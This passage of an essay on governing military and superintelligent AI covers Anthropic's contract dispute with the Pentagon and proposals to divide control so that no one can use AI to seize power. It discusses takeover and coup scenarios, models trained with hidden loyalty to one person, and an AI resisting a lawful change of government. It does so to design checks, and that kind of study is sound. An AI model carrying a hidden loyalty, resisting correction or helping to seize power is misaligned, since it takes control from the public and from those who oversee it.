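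Rival suppliers made Anthropic's refusal much less effective. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that OpenAI made a new deal with the department after the break. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater", though he was not an impartial judge of a competitor. MeriTalk reports that the department had completed about two thirds of its move away from Anthropic by June, and Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* adds that the department planned to finish by 30 September.

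Earlier refusals had similar results. In 2016, Apple refused to write software to unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone, so the FBI paid someone else to get into it. In 2018, after employees protested, Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and other companies took over the work. Suppliers could refuse more effectively together, but agreeing to do so might break competition law. Each supplier would also profit by leaving the agreement, as farmers did by staying outside the cooperatives Galbraith described.

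Anthropic had more influence where no rival could match its product, but that influence would last only until one did. After the company announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, White House officials discussed working with it. News reports cited by Lin indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had started using the model.

Nobody could make Anthropic keep its limits. It had already given up most of its restrictions during the negotiations and could have given up the last two at any time, much as it dropped its voluntary pledge to pause development. The Americans whom the terms protected were not parties to the contract and had no right to enforce it. In February 2025, Google withdrew its promise not to build AI for weapons, and it did not ask anyone outside the company first. Amodei's convictions seem sincere, since he risked billions for them, but people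 who depend on them are in much the same position as the slave of a kind master, who is treated well only as long as the master chooses.

The courts at least partly restrained the department's treatment of Anthropic. Neither court decided whether the department may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to kill without human approval, because no one had asked them to rule on that. The lawsuits protected the public only indirectly, by making it somewhat safer for a company to object.

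Congress did less. The 2010 law requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that didn't discuss any, and Congress did not ask for more. Levinson and Pildes would expect this when the president's party controls both houses. Congress's earlier choice of words still had a large influence on the outcome, because Anthropic won under a law that refers to adversaries and lost under one that refers to any person.

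### What a statute would have changed

Suppose Congress had already forbidden the department to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, or to let weapons kill people without human approval.

| | Anthropic's contract terms | A statute |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | The department, when it uses Claude | The department, whichever model it uses |
| Who can end it | Anthropic, or the department by changing supplier | Congress, by a public vote |
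| Who can enforce it | Anthropic, if it learns of a breach | Courts, inspectors and congressional committees, if the law gives them access |
| What a supplier who insists on it is asking for | A limit of its own choosing | Obedience to the law |

Anthropic could then have accepted the "all lawful uses" clause, since the clause would have excluded both uses the company feared. The department could not have avoided the limits by turning to OpenAI. It would also have lost its best argument, because elected representatives would have set the limits.

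Officials can still evade a statute in secret. From 2006, the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, relying on a secret court's interpretation of the Patriot Act. Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed the programme in 2013, and two years later a federal appeals court held that the Act did not authorise it. People who suspect such surveillance also struggle to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to another surveillance programme because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was certain to intercept their communications.

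A useful statute would give independent inspectors access to records of what the department asks its models to do. It would also need to define human decision-making carefully, because an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour is not really deciding on each one. Congress could also protect suppliers by limiting the 2018 law to adversaries. The department could then still refuse to buy a model whose restrictions it disliked, but it could not treat the developer as a saboteur for having them.

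## Proposals to divide control over the most powerful AI systems

A statute restrains a government only if someone can make officials obey it. Judges need other people to carry out their orders, and presidents need soldiers and civil servants, any of whom might refuse. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, would make the people who carry out orders unnecessary, so whoever controlled it could ignore the law.

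### The objection from overwhelming capability

In the essay's scenario, DARPA builds the first superintelligence and the official in charge of training it decides to seize power. If the president sends the army to capture the data centres, the superintelligence defeats the army. If Congress orders DARPA to hand over control, the official refuses, and Congress has even fewer ways to force him than the president had. Elections and courts might continue, but only as long as he let them. Even if he governed well, everyone else would be in the position of a slave with a kind master.

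In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion while criticising people who want the United States to race China to superintelligence. Those people assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman don't defend this assumption, but they point out that if it is true, the company, project leader or security agency in control of the system could also overpower the rest of its own country, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed.

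The objection depends partly on how fast AI improves. Katzke and Futerman think that if progress were gradual, other states could build comparable systems or attack the project before it was finished. The first superintelligence would also have to be able to prevent nuclear retaliation. According to the forum essay, democracy might survive slow progress if many people held AI at every stage and no new generation could overpower all the copies of the previous one. But the essay argues that developers are unlikely to share their systems so widely, because the best ones need supercomputers and are worth more to a company that keeps them to itself.

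Katzke and Futerman expect a race to leave no time for public debate and to push governments to hide their work. But they also think the United States could not conceal such a project from China, whose spies could watch its energy use, supply chains and researchers. If so, a congressional committee could presumably find it as well. The committee would most need to know whose orders the model follows, though, and it could not learn that from data on electricity use.

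The third premise is that machines will replace people who could refuse to take part in illegal acts. *Liberty by Design* observes that institutions often avoid such acts because employees might refuse or tell the public, and that most soldiers would not fire on civilians. A fully automated army would remove the possibility of refusal. South Korea's Constitutional Court found that when President Yoon declared martial law, the National Assembly was able to vote against him partly because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

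Suppose a seizure of power fails if even one person it depends on refuses to help, and each of them independently has a 90% chance of obeying.

| People the seizure depends on | Chance that all of them obey |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.003% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 5 | 59% |
| None | 100% |

Real conspirators pick people they trust, and a coup can survive a few refusals, so the true chances would be higher. The table still shows that partial automation can be dangerous, since replacing 15 of the 20 people raises the chance of success from 12% to 59%.

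A reader who replied to the forum essay thought its conclusion was too strong. Dozens of developers in rival countries are building powerful AI, which makes a monopoly less likely. The United States had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but could not use it to establish stable governments. People inside a project might defect or sabotage it, and data centres depend on the surrounding country for electricity and workers.

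The reply is a good reason to doubt that a seizure would succeed by default. But most of it assumes that human cooperation will remain necessary. The American effort in Afghanistan failed partly because Afghan soldiers stopped fighting for the government it supported, and a ruler with automated soldiers wouldn't have that problem. The electricity supply is a more useful check for now, since someone outside the project can usually cut it off. It will be less useful if data centres have their own power stations and machines to guard them.

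Even if the objection is right, a law can still work while a project depends on outsiders for money, chips, electricity and staff. Proposals to divide control therefore have to take effect before anyone has an overwhelming system, or prevent anyone from having sole control of one.

### The narrow corridor

Measures to prevent a seizure of power must still leave a government that can protect people. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that liberty lasts only where the state and society are both strong and neither overpowers the other. Borrowing from Hobbes, they called a state that dominates society a Despotic Leviathan, and a state too weak to govern an Absent Leviathan. The corridor lies between these two, where society keeps a capable state under control.

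*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses AI models to score countries' histories on the strength of state and society. It finds that Britain stayed inside the corridor as both grew stronger, while China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 moved towards despotism. The Democratic Republic of the Congo finished with low scores of about 3.2 for both, compared with 5.7 for the state and 6.4 for society in Colombia. The scores need some caution because the paper describes a rise in Congolese state power under Mobutu followed by a collapse around independence in 1960, but Mobutu did not take full power until 1965.

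Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier applied the idea to AI in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025). They argued that AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government might use it to watch everyone and to replace officials who exercise their own judgement, or companies and other groups might gain so much capability that the government lost the legitimacy and the means to govern them. In 2023, the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part II* had described liberal democracy as the by-product of a technological balance that AI would almost certainly change.

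Republicans would recognise the two dangers as vertical and horizontal domination, and a good division of control has to prevent both. If a project's overseers can all veto each other, the project might be unable to oppress anyone, but also unable to stop a criminal group with a slightly older model.

### Preventing a coup from inside

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, contains the most detailed proposals. It identifies three ways AI could help a small group seize power and recommends measures against each.

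| Danger | Main measures | What would block a seizure |
|---|---|---|
| AI that openly obeys one leader replaces soldiers and officials | Rules that government AI must not help with a coup, and that no single person may direct enough military systems to stage one | The AI refuses, or other commanders withhold the systems they control |
| Someone hides a loyalty to himself in models that others will use | Strong security, and audits by several independent groups | Auditors find the loyalty before the army or government installs the model |
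| A few people keep the strongest capabilities for themselves | Disclosure of what models can do and how developers use their computing power, and shared access for several institutions | Others notice the preparations and have comparable AI with which to resist |

One proposal is for governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to avoid a single central AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If three suppliers each provided a third of an army's drones, a conspirator who had corrupted one supplier would face twice as many drones as he controlled.

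Training AI to refuse orders for a coup would partly replace the soldiers and officials who might have refused. Katzke and Futerman make the same comparison, and think a superintelligence would have to follow constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. But whoever trains the AI could train the refusal out again. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* considers making the commitment permanent, but points out that nobody could then correct a mistake in it. An AI that mistook a lawful change of government for a coup might resist it, and no one could stop the AI.

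Constitutions usually make amendment difficult without forbidding it. A similar rule for AI could require several institutions that don't answer to the same person to agree before developers change a model's commitments, including what it refuses to do. Those refusals would then be a form of constitutional constraint, enforced partly by software and partly by the people who control changes to it.

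Shared access is a limited form of diffusion. It lets courts, legislators and rival agencies check a project without anyone publishing the model weights, so it should do less to help someone make a virus than releasing them would. It also keeps the government able to act, which matters if the danger is an Absent Leviathan. But an institution that depends on the project for its AI can lose access when it most needs it. Shared access protects people better if some of the models come from a different developer or run on computers the project doesn't control.

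These proposals take time to carry out. In an interview with Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson warned that AI might compress decades of technological development into a few years, and that democratic institutions might struggle to keep up. If a legislature only starts debating auditors after a developer has automated its research, it may be too late.

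### Constitutions for companies

In *The Enlightened Absolutists*, the political economist Andrew Hall (2026) distinguishes dictatorship by a company, by a government that controls AI, and by an AI. He thinks all three are problems of unchecked power. His main example is the constitution Anthropic published for Claude, which tells the model to resist illegitimate concentrations of power, even by Anthropic.

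Hall admires the document but denies that it is a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and can rewrite it whenever it likes. He compares Anthropic to Frederick the Great of Prussia, who believed in religious tolerance and opposed torture, but left no structure binding his successors to those values. Anthropic's values could change just as easily after a sale, a stock market listing or a change of chief executive.

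Hall wants constraints that the powerful have reason to obey even when they would prefer not to. His model is Douglass North and Barry Weingast's well-known account of England after the revolution of 1688. English kings had often changed the terms of their loans, so lenders were wary and credit was expensive. After 1688, the king needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or alter a loan. Parliament promised to fund the government, and the king knew that Parliament could remove him, so both sides had reason to keep the bargain.

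As a first step, Hall proposes an outside board of five to seven people solely to prevent the three kinds of dictatorship. Anthropic would sign a contract giving the board access to safety tests, deployment decisions and internal discussions. The board could delay any deployment for 90 days while independent experts reviewed it, and employees could trigger a delay by petition. A company that feared losing ground could promise to accept the board once its rivals accepted equivalent ones.

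Such a board would restrain a company more than a voluntary policy does, provided that the company could not dismiss the board's members or change the contract on its own. It would be most useful against a developer that planned to release something dangerous. It might do little against one that intended to seize power with an unreleased model, because the developer could keep using the model on its own computers. To prevent that, the board would need the power to delay internal use and a way to find out about it.

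In 1688 Parliament could refuse the king money, but a board with only a contract would have to sue, and the objection from overwhelming capability is that the court's ruling may have no effect. The board would be closer to Parliament's position if the companies that supply electricity, chips and rented data centres had promised to stop supplying any developer that defied it. Some of those suppliers have invested in the same developers, so they might hesitate to do this.

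### Checks among public bodies

In *Bounding Power ~∞* (2024), Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh treat control of a superintelligence as a problem for republican constitutions. In Deudney's general theory, people are secure when powers restrain one another, but nothing could counterbalance the practically unlimited power that the infinity sign represents. Katzke and Futerman cite the essay when they suggest that superintelligence may be incompatible with democratic institutions, and that the best possible outcome might then be an enlightened despot.

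Deudney's theory therefore most strongly supports restraints on building such a system. States could agree not to build one alone, and each could send inspectors to the others' data centres. Katzke and Futerman think such inspections could work, because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That seems less true in 2026, when companies sell some of their strongest models to banks, software firms and armies. Inspectors might have to judge what a data centre is being used to train, which is much harder than counting its chips.

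Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose a federal system of checks for a world in which AI is already powerful. They treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and companies. They describe five kinds of power these actors have over one another: economic power, physical power, formal authority, power over knowledge, and power over public narratives. They want many centres of authority at different levels instead of one AI regulator, with each kind of actor able to check the others.

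Dividing control over the most powerful AI systems would block a seizure of power by making control of one institution insufficient. A president might control the army but still need a company's models, a state's electricity and the cooperation of courts and the press. The proposal also explains why a person could gain power without violence, for example by controlling the AI that most people use to learn about politics.

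Calling AI an actor is difficult for republican theorists, since Pettit holds that only an agent who could deserve praise or blame can dominate anyone. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say their claim is about what AI systems do and doesn't make them persons. Even so, a check on "the AI" might leave its owner free to act through it. Until AI systems act independently, it is safer to ask who can change each system and who can stop that person.

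*Locked Down* accepts that advanced AI creates real security risks, but warns against leaving it to intelligence agencies or political appointees. Its more limited recommendation is to divide power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and outside bodies. This has a better chance of keeping a country inside the corridor than a design in which everyone can veto everything, because the government would keep the capability and only control over it would be divided. Madison's condition still applies, so the civilian agency must be able to withhold something the intelligence agency needs, and its officials must have a reason to do so.

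### Deterrence between states

A president who controlled every institution at home might still face foreign rivals. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states can already stop each other from gaining a monopoly on superintelligence. A state that saw a rival getting close could spy on the project, secretly corrupt its training, attack its computers or power supply, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. The rival would expect this and hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

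"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) describes a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's AI project that seeks unilateral dominance. To make this deterrence more stable, the paper recommends that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and accept inspections that reduce false alarms. Power would stay divided among the states able to carry out such sabotage, without any of them having to trust the others' intentions.

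Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, but sabotage of a superintelligence project has to come before the system exists, because afterwards it might be impossible. A state that waits for proof may wait too long, so it has reason to attack on weak evidence. Its rival has reason to hide progress and concentrate the work in a few secure places. Concentration makes the project easier to bomb and harder for the public to oversee, and Katzke and Futerman suggest that secrecy also makes public oversight harder. They warn that a state might start with a limited strike, hoping the war would stay limited.

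Katzke and Futerman prefer a verified agreement and use a simple game to explain why states might keep it. Each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back has an expected payoff of 10p, while racing has an expected payoff of 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9.

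The result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If that value were 9 instead of 2, a state would hold back only if it were more than 50% confident that its rival would too. At 10 or more, it would never do better by holding back. Katzke and Futerman think the value is low because even the winner risks war, losing control of the system and losing its own democracy. The last risk would not deter a ruler who wants to end democracy, so the agreement is least secure where one person decides.

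Deterrence between states also does little to protect the people inside them. A government that used AI only to control its own citizens might give foreign rivals no reason to attack. Countries unable to carry out sabotage would have to rely on the restraint of those that could. At best, the arrangement prevents one state from dominating the world but leaves many people exposed to domination by their own governments and by several foreign ones.

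### When people are permanently outmatched

Most of these proposals aim to stop a person from misusing AI. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether people could be free under an authority that was itself a superintelligence. He considers the most favourable case he can, in which the system tries to do its job, it has authority over only a few matters, human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and its mandate expires unless they renew it.

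Rost tests this authority for legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction, non-domination, limits on its scope, and resilience to failure, and finds structural problems with four of them. Better institutions might limit its scope and make the system as a whole more resilient, but Rost thinks political theory has no answer yet for legitimacy and non-domination. When an ordinary institution dominates people, republicans recommend replacing its officials or narrowing its powers. Neither remedy is available if the domination comes from a permanent difference in ability. People would have a legal right to override the system, but they might be unable to tell when they should, or to do it if the system resisted.

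He also explains why adding more checks may not help. As with Madison's checks, several are safer than one only if they are independent. A central bank can be hard to understand, but legislators can still question it in hearings, judge whether prices are rising too fast, and replace its governors. If people can't assess a superintelligence's decisions, then its explanations, the hearings and the threat of dismissal all fail together.

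One could object that Rost tests a superhuman system by standards only human institutions can meet. He replies that existing institutions do well on some of his tests and badly on others, so the tests aren't rigged, and that the result exposes an assumption political theorists had never needed to state. This reply is fair, but his conclusion is harder to avoid for non-domination than for legitimacy. If researchers learned to translate a system's reasoning into terms people could follow, its decisions might become legitimate on his account, but the system could still overpower anyone who disagreed.

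Rost suggests that any workable arrangement would need several superintelligent systems that check each other. *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* argues that rival systems would treat people better if people could leave one for another. On this argument, even a single system might restrain itself because it would gain from people's continued output, but it would still control them as an owner controls property.

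Rivalry between the systems would offer people more protection, but would leave them like a small country between two empires. Such a country may be safe while the empires compete, but it has no say if they agree to divide it. People would have non-domination only if they could direct at least one of the systems themselves, which again raises the question of who controls that system.

### An attempted seizure

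Suppose a government has brought its best AI researchers into one project, and the director decides to take power. The table compares a project that he controls alone with one that adopts several of the proposals.

| What he needs to do | One director controls everything | Several institutions share control |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model obey him | He orders a few engineers to retrain it | Any change to its basic commitments needs outside approval, and independent auditors test the result |
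| Run enough copies | He assigns the computing power | A separate company runs the data centres and reports unexplained use |
| Keep the plan secret | His security office decides who may talk to Congress | Staff can go to an inspector who works for Congress |
| Take over the armed forces | They already use his model | They use models from several suppliers, under separate commanders |
| Defeat any resistance | Nobody else has comparable AI | Other agencies and developers have models of the same generation |

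If a single director controls the project and plans to seize power, his engineers are the main people who could stop him. If he needs five of them and each independently has a 90% chance of obeying, he has about a 59% chance of succeeding. Congress may not learn of the plan until the armed forces stop supporting Congress.

In a project with divided control, someone trying to seize power has to deceive or win over people he didn't appoint, and do so before the model is strong enough to make them irrelevant. Suppose three officials, one each from a civilian agency, Congress and an independent court, must all approve any major change to the system or major use of it. Each independently has a 20% chance of approving a disguised seizure of power and a 95% chance of approving a legitimate response to an emergency, such as an epidemic.

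| Approvals needed | A seizure gets through | A legitimate response gets through |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 49% | 99.99% |
| Two of three | 10% | 99% |
| Three of three | 0.8% | 86% |

Requiring all three officials to agree gives the best protection from despotism, but it blocks about one legitimate response in seven, which could be disastrous in an epidemic. Requiring two is a reasonable compromise for urgent defence. Retraining the model's basic commitments is rarely urgent, so it could require all three. Any one official could also be allowed to pause the system for a few days, since a short pause usually does less harm than a coup. That power would need a limit, or one official could paralyse the project by using it repeatedly.

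The officials must also be independent in practice. If the president appointed all three and they always voted alike, a seizure would have a 20% chance of approval under every rule. Levinson and Pildes would expect something close to this when one party controls the government. Letting the opposition appoint one of the officials and giving all three long fixed terms would help.

No voting rule would help if the director had made an earlier model secretly loyal to him and the project now used that model to write code, test new models and guard its computers. He could then act without anyone's approval. The auditors would therefore have to examine the project's original models, using tools that those models had not built.
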